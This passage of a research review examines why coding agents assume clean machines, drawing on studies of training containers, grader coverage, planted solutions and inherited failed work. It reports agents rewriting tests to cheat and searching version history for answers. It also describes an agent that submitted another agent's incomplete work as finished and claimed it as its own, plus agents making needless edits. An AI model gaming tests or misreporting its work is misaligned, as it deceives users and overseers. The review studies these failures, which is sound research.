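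These studies contain little about files or software left over from earlier use. *Adapting Installation Instructions in Rapidly Evolving Software Ecosystems* (2023) notes that most earlier work on READMEs is about their structure and topics, and counting sections cannot show how many README authors considered what might already be on the reader's disk. The omissions that researchers do record are instead cases where something the program needs is missing and the instructions don't mention it.

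*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of projects with incomplete or incompatible requirements. A project may list the Python packages it needs but omit a system library, or depend on a prebuilt component that needs a newer version of the operating system's core library than the chosen image provides. Developers can easily forget to list a library that was installed on their own machine years ago for another purpose. Their instructions then appear to start from a new machine but work only on one that somebody has already used. A model that learns from such instructions may come to expect a computer that has no leftovers from earlier work but has every common library installed. Few real computers are like this, outside the prepared images of a service like GitHub's.

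### An indirect measure from EnvAgent

Cheng and colleagues also tested how well agents cope with such gaps. They gave Codex and Claude Code 54 software projects, 21 from published research and 33 from popular open-source software. For each project, the agent had to write a Dockerfile that would produce a container with the project installed. They ran each product with two models, and on average 23.5 of the 54 containers built and ran.

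Documentation alone does not explain the other 30.5, because EnvAgent, the researchers' own system, produced 43.5 working containers on average from the same projects with the same four models. EnvAgent builds each container, reads the errors, revises the Dockerfile and tries again. Codex and Claude Code often stopped after a failed attempt. Their runs averaged between 23 and 84 seconds, compared with between 12 and 43 minutes for EnvAgent. They produced about 300 tokens of output on average, enough for one Dockerfile and little else.

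The results with Claude Opus 4, the strongest of the four models, limit how much missing documentation can explain. With this model, Claude Code failed on 29 projects and EnvAgent failed on 5. In at least 24 of the 29 cases, the files and error messages together held enough information for the same model to succeed. Gaps in the documentation may still have caused many of Claude Code's failures, and Cheng and colleagues give no breakdown of causes, but those gaps cannot account for most of the difference between the two systems. The models are also old by 2026 standards, and the researchers chose cheap ones to isolate the effect of the harness, so the counts are of little use for predicting how current agents would score.

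Errors helped the systems fix only the problems that produced them. The researchers ran 2,108 checks across the 54 projects to test whether each container had the right files, tools and settings and could do its job. Dividing the combined score by the share of containers that worked gives the average score for working containers, which was between 43% and 67% for Codex and Claude Code, depending on the model, and between 67% and 82% for EnvAgent. A container can build and start while its tests silently skip whatever depends on a missing component, and even EnvAgent, which kept repairing its work, left many such gaps.

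The experiment therefore provides evidence about the default assumption that the necessary software is present, but very little about the assumption that there is no clutter. The agents were building new containers from standard images, so there was no old `archive` folder for them to overwrite.

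## The case for reinforcement learning in newly created containers

The agents in that experiment worked in new containers because their task was to build one. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually starts in a new container regardless of the task, and this may happen tens of thousands of times. If it never finds anything unexpected there, it has no reason to learn to inspect the container before acting.

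### One training episode

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, describe a system for training coding agents in enough detail to follow a single episode. They used it to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, to repair faults in real software projects. An episode has six steps:

1. Before training, the developers prepare an image for each task. It contains a copy of the project with the fault still in it, along with the libraries the project needs.
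2. For each attempt, the system starts a container from that image, which typically takes about eight seconds.
3. The harness gives the model a description of the fault.
4. The model reads files, runs commands and edits code until it declares the work finished or reaches a limit. This takes 14 minutes on average.
5. The system copies the tests into the container and runs them. The reward is one if they pass and zero if they fail.
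6. The system removes the container.

Du and colleagues trained a model on 2,699 tasks, going through the set three times. The model made eight attempts at each task per pass, for about 65,000 episodes in all, and training favoured the actions in attempts that earned more reward than the average for their group of eight. Every attempt ran in a "fresh, isolated sandbox", so the model began each task 24 times from the same files, and nothing it left behind in one attempt could affect another.

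Starting all eight attempts from the same state makes their rewards comparable. If the third attempt inherited files from the second, a difference in reward might come from those files rather than from anything the model did. An identical starting state can still be cluttered. An image could include old build folders and stale settings, as long as all eight attempts started with them. Containers are clean because of how developers make the images, not because the comparison requires it.

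Du and colleagues reduced the version history in their images to a single commit while the agent worked, because agents had been looking up the correct repair there, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. A developer's own copy of a project often has years of commits, several branches and some unfinished work, none of which an agent trained this way sees.

Unlike pretraining, the reinforcement learning that Du and colleagues use trains the model only on text it generated itself, with the output of commands serving purely as context. Pretraining can teach a model to predict what a file listing will contain, while this kind of reinforcement learning changes how often the model requests a listing. It therefore affects the habit of checking more directly than it affects the prior. However, the model's written reasoning is part of the text it generates, so training could also reinforce a remark such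 as "this folder should be empty".

### Machines built from a specification

Du and colleagues started from real projects, but other researchers have language models invent both the task and the machine. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,255 command-line tasks made this way, in areas such as file management, log analysis and databases.

A language model first writes a request like one a user might make, and a hidden description of the exact files, paths and results involved. It then writes a container definition and tests that check that the files, folders and running programs the task needs are present at the start. If these tests fail, the model uses the errors to revise the container, up to three times. If there is still no valid container, the system discards the task. The model also writes the final tests that decide the reward, and the system confirms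 that they fail before any work is done.

That last condition is necessary because an agent learns nothing from a task that is already complete. But it also rules out a common situation on real machines, where somebody has done the same job before and the correct output is still there. A container with an outdated output file could pass, but only if the model put one in.

A language model that writes a container definition seems unlikely to add clutter often unless prompted. The container holds a standard operating system image and whatever the model wrote into the definition. If models learn from text to leave clutter unmentioned, they will also leave it out of the definitions they write, so the containers will actually lack it. An agent that trains in such a container will then find that its assumptions are correct. Nobody appears to have tested whether the habit carries over from text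 to containers. If it does, it would be hard to tell whether agents trained in generated environments learned to expect clean ones from text or from the containers.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method on a larger scale. Gemini 3 Pro generated its 14,601 tasks from combinations of nine attributes, including subject, difficulty, programming language and the kind of user making the request. Some tasks need 30 to 60 commands, and some come with an image, a recording or several connected services. None of the nine attributes covers how long the machine has been in use or what earlier work has left on it.

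In such a container the closed-world assumption is nearly always right. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) works differently. It reconstructs workspaces from recorded runs of earlier agents, then generates new tasks within or across those workspaces, some with several rounds of requests. A later request presumably starts from whatever the earlier ones left behind, which is closer to how people use agents.

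### Which environments survive

Developers then discard many of the environments they have made. Gandhi and colleagues had o3, an OpenAI model, attempt each task 16 times and kept only the tasks it solved at least once, which eliminated about half. Du and colleagues began with 36,884 tasks, of which 22,806 met basic requirements and 21,681 also built and graded correctly. They kept the 2,699 that a smaller model solved one to three times in four attempts.

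This selection helps training. If all eight attempts at a task earn the same reward, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them. In one comparison by Du and colleagues, training on 951 screened tasks improved the model, while training on a random sample of 951 unscreened tasks did not. The filters also remove tasks that are impossible because of a mistake in the container or the tests.

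But a filter based on another agent's success also depends on that agent's assumptions. Suppose a task has a trap, such as a folder that should be empty but contains files the grader will look for later, and an agent succeeds exactly when it looks in the folder first. The task's chance of passing the filter then depends on how often the screening agent looks. The table gives that chance under three filters. The two-attempt filter comes from *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026), which screened Ivison and colleagues' tasks with GPT-5.4.

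| How often the screening agent looks first | Kept if solved at least once in 16 attempts | Kept if solved at least once in 2 | Kept if solved 1 to 3 times in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 56% | 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 97% | 36% | 59% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

When the screening agent rarely looks, the filters remove most trap tasks because they seem unsolvable, even though they could teach another agent to look. When it always looks, the filter on the right removes them as too easy. The frequencies are invented, and the effect is modest if the agent looks in one out of five attempts and has 16 attempts. Still, the stricter filters would remove many of the few traps that occur by accident.

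Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort their 14,601 tasks by fault, and it found 177 (1.2%) in which the instruction contradicted the environment. The researchers repaired most tasks with other common faults but dropped all 177. Some were probably impossible, and training on those could reward a model at random. On a real machine, though, a user's description is often out of date, and an agent has to inspect the machine to find out.

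Whole projects can also drop out of training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKSMITH*, trained a model to build containers for existing software and found that many projects never reach the stage where their tests can run, partly because of undocumented requirements. Even their model succeeded on only 39.7% of tasks in a benchmark of such builds. The projects that reach training are therefore more likely to be well maintained and easy to install.

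A similar selection applies to demonstrations for fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues keep only successful runs, discard those with too many turns, and compress the rest to remove steps that add little information. Keeping only successes would favour careful agents if the machines contained traps, because careless runs would fail more often, but in a clean container careless runs succeed too. The limits on length then slightly discourage inspection, and a listing that shows an empty folder could easily count as a step that adds little. Ivison and colleagues, however, keep failed and incomplete runs in their demonstrations.

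### When a check pays

Whether an agent gains by checking depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the state is not what the agent assumes, *L* the loss if it acts on the wrong assumption, and *c* the cost of checking. Assume for now that a check always reveals the problem and that the agent then avoids it. An agent that skips the check loses *L* with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *pL*. An agent that checks loses *c* every time. Checking therefore pays when

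*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ *L*.

If training containers always match the assumption, *p* is zero and so is *pL*. If checking lowers average reward even slightly, reinforcement learning will then tend to make agents check less, however great the possible loss. If checking has no effect on average reward, training exerts no pressure either way, and the model is likely to keep whatever habit it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning.

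Suppose losing the reward for a task counts as a loss of 1 and a check counts as a loss of 0.01. During training, checking is worthwhile only if the assumption is false more than 1% of the time. In real use, the worst outcome may be much worse than a failed task. If destroying a user's data is as bad as failing a hundred tasks, *L* is 100 and the threshold falls to 0.01%.

An assumption that is false 0.5% of the time lies between these thresholds. In training, skipping the check has an expected loss of 0.005, half the loss from checking, so the agent does best to skip it. On the user's machine, skipping the check has an expected loss of 0.5, fifty times the loss from checking. An agent that learns the best policy for training can therefore have a bad one for real use, even if the assumption is false equally often in both places. The assumption is probably false more often on a machine that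 has been in use for years.

The 177 discarded tasks made up 1.2% of the original collection, just above the 1% threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile. This comparison assumes that a check could have rescued every one of them, which is unlikely, and the 0.01 penalty for checking is only an example. Still, it suggests that a small share of awkward environments might matter more than its size implies.

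The formula needs two adjustments. First, because a check may miss a problem, *p* should count only the problems that the check would reveal. The September script's precaution against symbolic links, for example, missed the junctions. Second, the formula should account for the speed of learning. If checking lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 79%, the drop will not be detectable in a batch of 512 attempts, because chance alone would shift a comparison between two halves of the batch by about 3.5 percentage points. Over 65,000 attempts, the random error falls to about a third of a point. A one-point drop would therefore have a real but weak effect on learning over a run as long as that of Du and colleagues, and a much smaller drop would probably have no visible effect.

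A model could also learn to recognise signs that it is in a container and behave differently when they are absent. For example, Du and colleagues' containers keep the project in a folder called `/testbed`, which is rare on a laptop. Training only in containers gives the model no feedback on how to act elsewhere, so its behaviour on a laptop depends on how its habits generalise.

Yao and colleagues offer some evidence that such habits carry over. They distinguish skills, such as writing a valid search command, from behaviours that extend over several steps, such as inspecting the environment before acting. In their experiments, reinforcement learning mostly changed the behaviours. After they trained a model on about 800 debugging and system tasks, its success rate on a mixed set of unseen tasks rose from 32.3% to 49.2%, with gains on data and numerical tasks that it had not practised. Several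 behaviours also changed in those areas. However, all of these tasks ran in the same kind of generated container, so the experiment shows transfer between subjects but does not test whether a habit would transfer to someone's laptop.

### What a check costs during training

Checking the environment usually doesn't lower the reward directly. Gandhi and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues, and Du and colleagues all base the reward on the final tests, so a successful run with ten file listings gets the same reward as one with none. But the length of a run is limited, so each check leaves less room for the rest of the task.

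Those limits differ widely. Gandhi and colleagues allow 16 turns, with one command in each, and about 16,000 tokens per conversation. A single listing uses one of the 16 turns, and if one run in a hundred fails for lack of that turn, the listing lowers the success rate by 0.01, as in the example. Ivison and colleagues allow 64 commands for tasks that typically take their model 25 to 30, so an extra listing seldom changes the outcome. Du and colleagues allow 170,000 tokens per response, and responses averaged 43,500 at the start of training. If the derivation is right, the pressure against checking should be strongest in the first of these systems and close to zero in the last. Comparing the three directly would not settle whether it is right, because they use different models and tasks, but anyone could vary the limit within one system and count the listings.

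Yao and colleagues add an explicit penalty for any turn in which both the command and its output closely resemble those of an earlier turn. They want to stop agents from repeating themselves. This was a serious problem for Gandhi and colleagues, whose best model got stuck in a loop in 39% of its failures on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of difficult command-line tasks. Under Yao and colleagues' penalty, an agent can still look at a folder once, but it is penalised if it looks again and finds the same thing.

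In a container with no other users, a folder changes only when the agent or a program it started changes it, so looking again is usually wasteful. On a shared machine, looking again can show the agent that a colleague has saved a new file. The penalty applies to looks that find no change, but the agent cannot know in advance which those will be.

The researchers also tried the opposite, rewarding agents for verifying their work before declaring it complete. Agents verified more often, but their average score on four benchmarks did not improve, so Yao and colleagues left the reward out of their final method. They kept the penalty for repetition, which did improve the score. The reward was for checking the result of the work, whereas a default-state assumption is about the environment before the work begins. Even so, the decision shows a second way clean environments can discourage caution.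 Developers choose training methods by their benchmark scores, and they have little reason to reward a precaution that prevents no failures on the benchmark.

### Damage the grader does not inspect

Clutter in the container would not be enough to teach an agent to check, because the loss in the formula is a loss of reward, and the reward depends only on what the grader inspects. Suppose an agent runs the three commands from the start of this reference in a container where `archive` already holds last year's files, and overwrites several of them. If the grader confirms only that the new files are in `archive` and that `data` is gone, the agent still gets full reward. *L* is zero, so *pL* is zero even if every training container has an old `archive` folder.

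Graders often check too little of the final state. Before repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 76.4% of Ivison and colleagues' tasks had graders too weak to test it fully, so a model could pass without finishing the job. A grader that misses part of the requested result is unlikely to detect damage to files unrelated to the request. The researchers repaired nearly all of these tasks, and a model trained on the corrected set scored 65.6% on a lighter version of Terminal-Bench, compared with 59.8% for one trained on the original. But the repairs were meant to stop models from passing with incomplete work, and a grader can do that without checking anything else on the disk.

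Graders for software repairs run broader checks. In Du and colleagues' system, a repair must pass the tests for the fault without breaking tests that passed before. An agent therefore loses the reward if it deletes a source file the tests use, but not if it deletes a settings file or a folder of notes that no test reads. Careless damage to the test files also goes unpenalized, because the system restores them before grading. Restoring them is meant to stop agents from cheating by rewriting the tests, which they had attempted at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%.

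Some of Ivison and colleagues' tasks penalise side effects. In one type, the agent must write a filter that blocks every malicious input and leaves every harmless one intact, so an overly broad solution fails. A grader could protect files in a similar way by comparing everything outside the task's scope before and after the run. Any damage the grader missed would have no further consequences once the episode ended and the system removed the container, but on a user's machine it would persist.

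### CoinRun

An experiment with a video game shows how a consistent pattern in training can shape behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

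In the training levels, running to the right and going to the coin earned the same reward. A clean container creates the same ambiguity. An agent that checks whether `archive` is empty before copying files into it gets the same result as one that copies them without checking. The results differ only on a machine where the folder is not empty.

The comparison has limits. The CoinRun agents learned only from the game, while a language model has read about existing folders and the damage that careless commands can do. The experiment also concerns the goals agents learn, whereas a coding agent may have exactly the goal its user intends and be wrong only about the state of the machine. Finally, the agents that ran past the coin could see it on the screen, but a coding agent that doesn't list a folder's contents never sees what is there. In that respect, CoinRun is closer to the explanation that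 agents fail to use evidence they have already seen.

### Inspection that increased during training

The clearest evidence against a simple version of this explanation comes from the same system that illustrates it. Du and colleagues compared 420 runs from the beginning of training with 420 from the end, using the OpenHands harness:

| Behaviour | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
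| Files examined before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |
| Reads back a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduces the fault before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |

The number of files agents examined before their first edit doubled over training, so practice in fresh containers does not always discourage inspection. Part of the increase may reflect longer runs, since turns per run rose by 78% over the same training, but the agents clearly did not learn to save effort by inspecting less.

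This result is consistent with the derivation. The limits were so generous that these agents gave up almost nothing by making a check. The checks that became more common were also useful in the training tasks. Reading more files helps an agent find the fault in unfamiliar code, and reading a file back after editing it reveals whether the edit went wrong. For these checks *p* was well above zero, and an agent could gain reward by making them.

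This explanation risks fitting any result, because after the fact one can call any check that became more common useful and any that became rarer useless. A test would have to classify the checks beforehand by whether they are useful in a clean container. Listing a destination folder before writing to it, looking for uncommitted work before a reset and checking whether another process is using a file would all be useless there but valuable on a laptop. If these checks became rarer or stayed the same while reading source code became more common, the container explanation would gain strong support. If both kinds became more common, training would seem to have produced a general habit of inspection, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Du and colleagues' counts do not separate the two kinds, and each main configuration had only one training run.

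The result still rules out the claim that reinforcement learning in clean containers makes agents careless in general. Such training may instead teach agents to look for whatever caused failures during training, which rarely included leftovers from other people's work.

### What developers disclose

The companies behind the leading agents publish much less about their training than these research groups do. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning behind GPT-5-Codex in one sentence. The model trained on real-world coding tasks in "a variety of environments" and learned, among other things, to run tests repeatedly until they pass. "A variety of environments" could mean many projects, languages or operating systems, each in a clean container, or it could mean machines cluttered by years of use, so the description is compatible with any value of *p*.

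OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a cyber range, an emulated network on which the company tests how well a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. OpenAI acknowledges that the range has fewer "details and distractors from having been lived-in" than a real network, which makes the best route of attack easier to find. The range is used for evaluation, so this is not direct evidence about training environments. But it does show that a leading developer with good reason to make a test realistic found the traces of ordinary use hard to reproduce or not worth the effort.

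The same card mentions one exception to the undisturbed container, a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training. OpenAI therefore knew of at least one way real machines differ from containers that only the model uses, and changed the training to reflect it.

How much a mismatch matters also depends on where customers run the product. In the cloud version of Codex, the agent works in an isolated container hosted by OpenAI, where it is usually right to expect a clean start. In the local version, it works on the customer's own computer, where a sandbox by default restricts its edits to the current project folder. This protects the rest of the disk, but the agent can still destroy build leftovers and uncommitted edits, most of which are in the project folder.

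Yao and colleagues describe the principles behind the training environments of leading agents as "largely undisclosed". The detailed evidence in this section comes from open projects that trained models with 2 billion to 35 billion parameters. Commercial developers may build messier environments, use stricter graders or penalise long runs more heavily. To settle whether the evidence applies to their agents, it would help most to know what share of training episodes begin with leftovers on the machine and whether an agent loses any reward for destroying them.

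## The case that agents see the evidence and do not use it

Messier training containers might teach an agent to list `archive` before copying files into it, but the listing helps only if it changes what the agent does next. The output could show last year's files, and the agent could still run the same `cp` command it would have run without looking. If so, a mistaken prior explains at most part of the failure, because the agent already had the information it needed to correct that prior.

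To test this, researchers need to know both what the agent has seen and how it should respond. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, made this possible by leaving a complete answer to each task in a place where the agent would come across it.

### Answers left in plain view

The researchers call this method solution injection. They used it on Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Verified and AppWorld. SWE-Bench Verified is a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects, and in AppWorld an agent runs everyday errands in simulated apps. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, they put a script named `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, they added a command named `solution` to the list of apps, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

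A run counted as a discovery if any command's output showed the agent that the solution existed. It counted as an interaction if the agent used the solution's name in a command, for example to read or run the file. On Terminal-Bench, agents discovered the solution in 79–81% of runs and interacted with it in 37–50%. On SWE-Bench Verified, they discovered it in 53–98% and interacted with it in 6–17%. On AppWorld, they discovered it in over 90% and interacted with it in under 7%. The AppWorld prompt told agents to begin by reading the help page that lists the apps, so nearly all of them were bound to discover the solution.

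Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack environmental curiosity, which they define as the capability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant. To find out what happened in the runs without an interaction, they had a second language model read what the agent wrote in the three steps after each sighting. Combining their figures for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gives roughly this breakdown of 100 runs:

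| Outcome | Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never saw the solution | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent saw it and interacted with it | 37 | 1 | 17 |
| Agent saw it and never mentioned it | 22 | 76 | 78 |
| Agent mentioned it but made no plan to use it | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Agent rejected it, or planned to use it and didn't | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In one AppWorld run, the agent listed all the apps, including `solution`, and immediately went on to read about the phone app. Engländer and colleagues say such agents don't register the solution as relevant. This claim goes slightly beyond their evidence, because an agent's written reasoning is not a full record of the computation behind its commands, and the second model would have missed any mention after the third step.

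A discovery could consist of just seeing a file name in a listing. That is limited exposure to the evidence, but it is relevant to the `archive` folder, whose name in a listing may be an agent's only warning.

### What raises and lowers the rate

More reasoning raised the interaction rate on two of the benchmarks. When Engländer and colleagues increased gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its interaction rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 11% to 28% to 37%. This was only partly because it saw the solution more often, since the rate also rose from 18% to 46% among runs in which it saw the solution. On SWE-Bench Verified, interaction rose from about 1% to 17%, while on AppWorld it stayed close to zero.

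Instructions also helped, though less than one might expect. The prompt used for the main Terminal-Bench figures told agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task. With that prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 37% of runs, compared with 23% with a plainer prompt. So even with high reasoning effort and an instruction to examine the file, it did not interact with the file in more than half of the runs where it had seen it.

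Adding an editing tool had the opposite effect. Engländer and colleagues first gave agents only a shell, then added a standard tool that replaces a chosen passage in a file. They tested two models in two harnesses on SWE-Bench Verified, and in all four combinations agents with the tool were less likely to use a solution they had seen. For gpt-oss-120b, the overall interaction rate fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one harness and from 16.0% to 8.4% in the other. The researchers conjecture that agents with a dedicated editor start editing without looking around first. Success rates on the ordinary benchmark rose, so a developer who chooses tools by their scores would add the editor without learning of the side effect.

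The effect of narrow fine-tuning is less clear. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning on demonstrations of AppWorld tasks and another on demonstrations of a broader range of command-line work. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but interacted with the solution in fewer runs (3.7% against 6.3%). Over ten attempts, it used the solution at least once on 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the broadly trained version, which also solved slightly more tasks at least once.

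On SWE-Bench Verified, however, a version trained on software repairs used the solution more often (21.5%) than the one trained on command-line work (14.8%). Training on the same kind of task therefore doesn't always make agents less likely to use the solution, and the evidence against narrow training comes mainly from AppWorld.

Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents learn this habit from demonstrations, in which a command's output nearly always fits the expert's plan. The model learns to fetch a particular piece of information and move on, and gets no practice at asking whether anything else in the output matters. If this is right, the second and third explanations may share a cause, since tidy training environments could produce both agents that seldom look and agents that look without taking in the result.

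They tried three ways of training the habit away: demonstrations with inquisitive first steps, files that disappeared and came back during a run, and disruptive steps that the agent had to recover from. None of these raised the interaction rate. This is some evidence against their account, since if it were right, environments that contradict the agent's plan should have helped somewhat. But a round of fine-tuning may be too little to undo a habit from much longer training.

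### Whether the agents were being honest

A file labelled as the solution looks like a leaked answer key. Developers don't want agents to use leaked answers, which is why Du and colleagues hid the version history from their agents. An agent that passes over `solution.sh` may be doing what its developers trained it to do. If so, a low interaction rate is a sign of integrity and can't be used to measure attention.

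Engländer and colleagues ask whether agents were avoiding the solution on purpose, though they don't discuss honesty by name. Among the runs in which gpt-oss-120b or the open model GLM-4.7 saw the solution but didn't use it, the second language model identified none in which the agent cited suspicion of a trap, and at most 4.9% in which the agent cited a preference for solving the task independently. The researchers also argue that deliberate avoidance would not weaken as reasoning effort increased. Neither point is conclusive, because a trained aversion might never appear in an agent's written reasoning, and longer reasoning might lead a model to override that aversion.

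In another test, the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to find the script and run it. It interacted with the file in 95% of runs and solved 81.7% of the tasks, compared with 55.9% when it had the script but no such instruction. The model could clearly use the solution, but an order from the user also gives permission, so an agent that had avoided the script out of honesty would respond to it just as an inattentive one would. A milder intervention was more informative. When the agent first saw the file, the researchers inserted a message asking it to reflect on whether anything it had observed could be relevant. This message gave no permission to use an answer key, yet interaction rose from 37% to 53%.

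The best evidence comes from renaming the solution file. When the solution on Terminal-Bench was in a file named `README.md`, gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 37.5% of runs, almost the same as for `solution.sh`. An agent can't tell that a README contains the solution until it opens the file, so reluctance to cheat can't explain why it left the file unopened. A more explicit filename didn't increase interaction either. On SWE-Bench Verified, agents interacted with a plain `SOLUTION.sh` in 8.4% of runs, compared with 7.0% for a file whose name identified it as the solution to that specific task and marked it to be read first.

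Honesty is therefore a poor explanation of the Terminal-Bench results. It could still explain much of the AppWorld result, where the interaction rate was lowest and the researchers did not try a neutral name.

An agent can also ignore a solution it sees and still do the task correctly. On a user's machine, signs that something is wrong matter more, and agents might be better or worse at noticing them.

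### Inherited work that looks finished

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when somebody has already attempted their task and got it wrong. They had three models attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects. They kept the final state of a run only if the agent had declared the task complete but the hidden tests still failed. Human reviewers then removed unsuitable cases, leaving 198 states, 165 from DeepSWE and 33 from Terminal-Bench.

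A new agent then received the original request and the machine as its predecessor had left it. Nobody told it about the earlier attempt. On DeepSWE, the earlier work appeared as uncommitted edits, which are common on developers' machines. On Terminal-Bench, it could also include installed software and running programs. Most of the DeepSWE work was nearly right, and the median inherited state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

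Li and colleagues compared each agent's success from these states with the same agent's success on the same tasks from a clean start. On DeepSWE, the results were:

| Agent | Success from a clean start | Success from inherited work | Failed runs that ended with exactly the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
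| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |

Success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE, and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench, when agents started from another agent's failed work instead of starting clean. From a clean start, the new agents passed 73–88% of the tests that the inherited work failed, but they passed only 14–48% of those tests when they started from that work. This suggests that the difficulty of the remaining work does not fully explain the drop.

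In every DeepSWE run, the agent inspected the inherited changes, although Li and colleagues count running `git status`, which only lists the changed files, as an inspection. Every agent had evidence that the project contained unfinished edits, even if some never read them closely. None discarded the work and started again, although they were free to. In failed runs, they kept between 86% and 99% of the lines their predecessor had written.

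The predecessors had often failed to change a file that the correct solution changes. The new agents changed at least one such file in 40–48% of their clean-start runs but in only 7–15% of their runs from inherited work. In many of the runs from inherited work, they read the file but did not change it.

In one DeepSWE task, the inherited work failed 11 tests that Gemini-3.8-Flash passed from a clean start. When Gemini started from the inherited work, it inspected the changes and ran the project's own tests, which passed. It submitted after 43 steps without changing any files, and in its closing message it claimed the earlier work as its own.

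Li and colleagues call this pattern acceptance bias. The agent decides what remains to be done based on the existing work, when it should compare that work with the request. This default-state assumption differs from the closed-world assumption behind the `archive` example. An agent with acceptance bias knows that the folder contains files and assumes that they are sound.

A prior could explain acceptance bias just as well as inattention could. In Du and colleagues' training environments, each episode starts with a project that is sound except for the fault described in the request and never contains someone else's failed attempt. An agent trained only on such projects would have good reason to trust whatever it found. The evidence against the inherited work was also less obvious than a labelled file, because the agent had to compare the code with the request to find it. A developer might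 even prefer an agent that leaves uncommitted edits alone, though the agent should then report that the work is incomplete rather than claim to have finished it.

GPT-6-Sol identified the defect in the earlier work and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined closely. Three of the other models each did so in at most 2 of 30. GPT-6-Sol still lost 32 points on DeepSWE, partly because many of its repairs failed.

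### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

Bug reports on real projects also commonly stay open after somebody has fixed the bug. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) applied the correct repair to each of 200 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, then gave agents the original bug report. The right response was to leave the program's code alone, although agents could add tests or comments. Five models made unnecessary changes to the code in 35–65% of cases, even though the repair was the latest entry in the version history.

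The researchers varied the instructions and examined what Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in each run, using another language model to label the steps:

| Instruction | Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | Recognised that the bug was already fixed | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 42.5% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 70.0% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is absent | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% |

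Instructing the agent to reproduce the bug made it better informed but no more likely to leave the code alone. In at least 14% of runs with that instruction, it recognised that the bug was gone and changed the code anyway. When the instruction also said to make no changes if the bug was absent, the agent recognised that the bug was gone about as often but left the code alone far more often. With GPT-5.4 mini, the share of runs that left the code alone rose from 47.5% to 88.5%. The labels for whether the agent recognised that the bug was gone are rough, since they agreed only moderately well with human labels, but the difference in behaviour doesn't depend on them.

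This is some of the clearest evidence for the third explanation. The agent had stated the information but acted as though it made no difference. Telling the agent that doing nothing could count as success changed its behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is responsible, because nearly all of its tasks require a change. Consistent with this, Gandhi and colleagues never give an agent a task that is already complete.

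More reasoning didn't help here. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of runs at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. In the experiments with planted solutions, more reasoning made gpt-oss-120b much more likely to follow up on what it saw. Those experiments used a different model, but they also posed a different kind of problem. Extra reasoning may help an agent notice something useful without changing its view of what it is supposed to deliver.

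Gloaguen and colleagues also tested 150 tasks in which the earlier repair was wrong and the agent should have changed the code. Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%, compared with 65.0% and 60.5% when the repair was correct. Both models therefore edited correct code more often than wrong code, by about 6 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 17 for GPT-5.4 mini. Only the second gap exceeds the margin of error. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks are not identical, but a competent maintainer would edit wrong code much more often than correct code. The instruction that prevented needless edits made this problem worse, raising the share of wrong repairs left alone to 81.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 93.6% for GPT-5.4 mini.

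Failing to compare the code with the request could explain two seemingly opposite faults in agents, making needless changes to finished work and accepting unfinished work. Whether they edit would then depend on how the task is worded and how complete the existing work looks.

### Commands issued before any inspection

An agent can't ignore evidence that it never collected. Among the runs where Sonnet 4.6 received only the bug report and made a needless edit, it had recognised in only 26% that the bug was already fixed. It had checked the version history in 31% and tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 30%. Even if no run included both checks, at least 38% included neither. In those runs, the agent assumed that a reported bug still exists, and a failure to use evidence explains little about why it assumed this.

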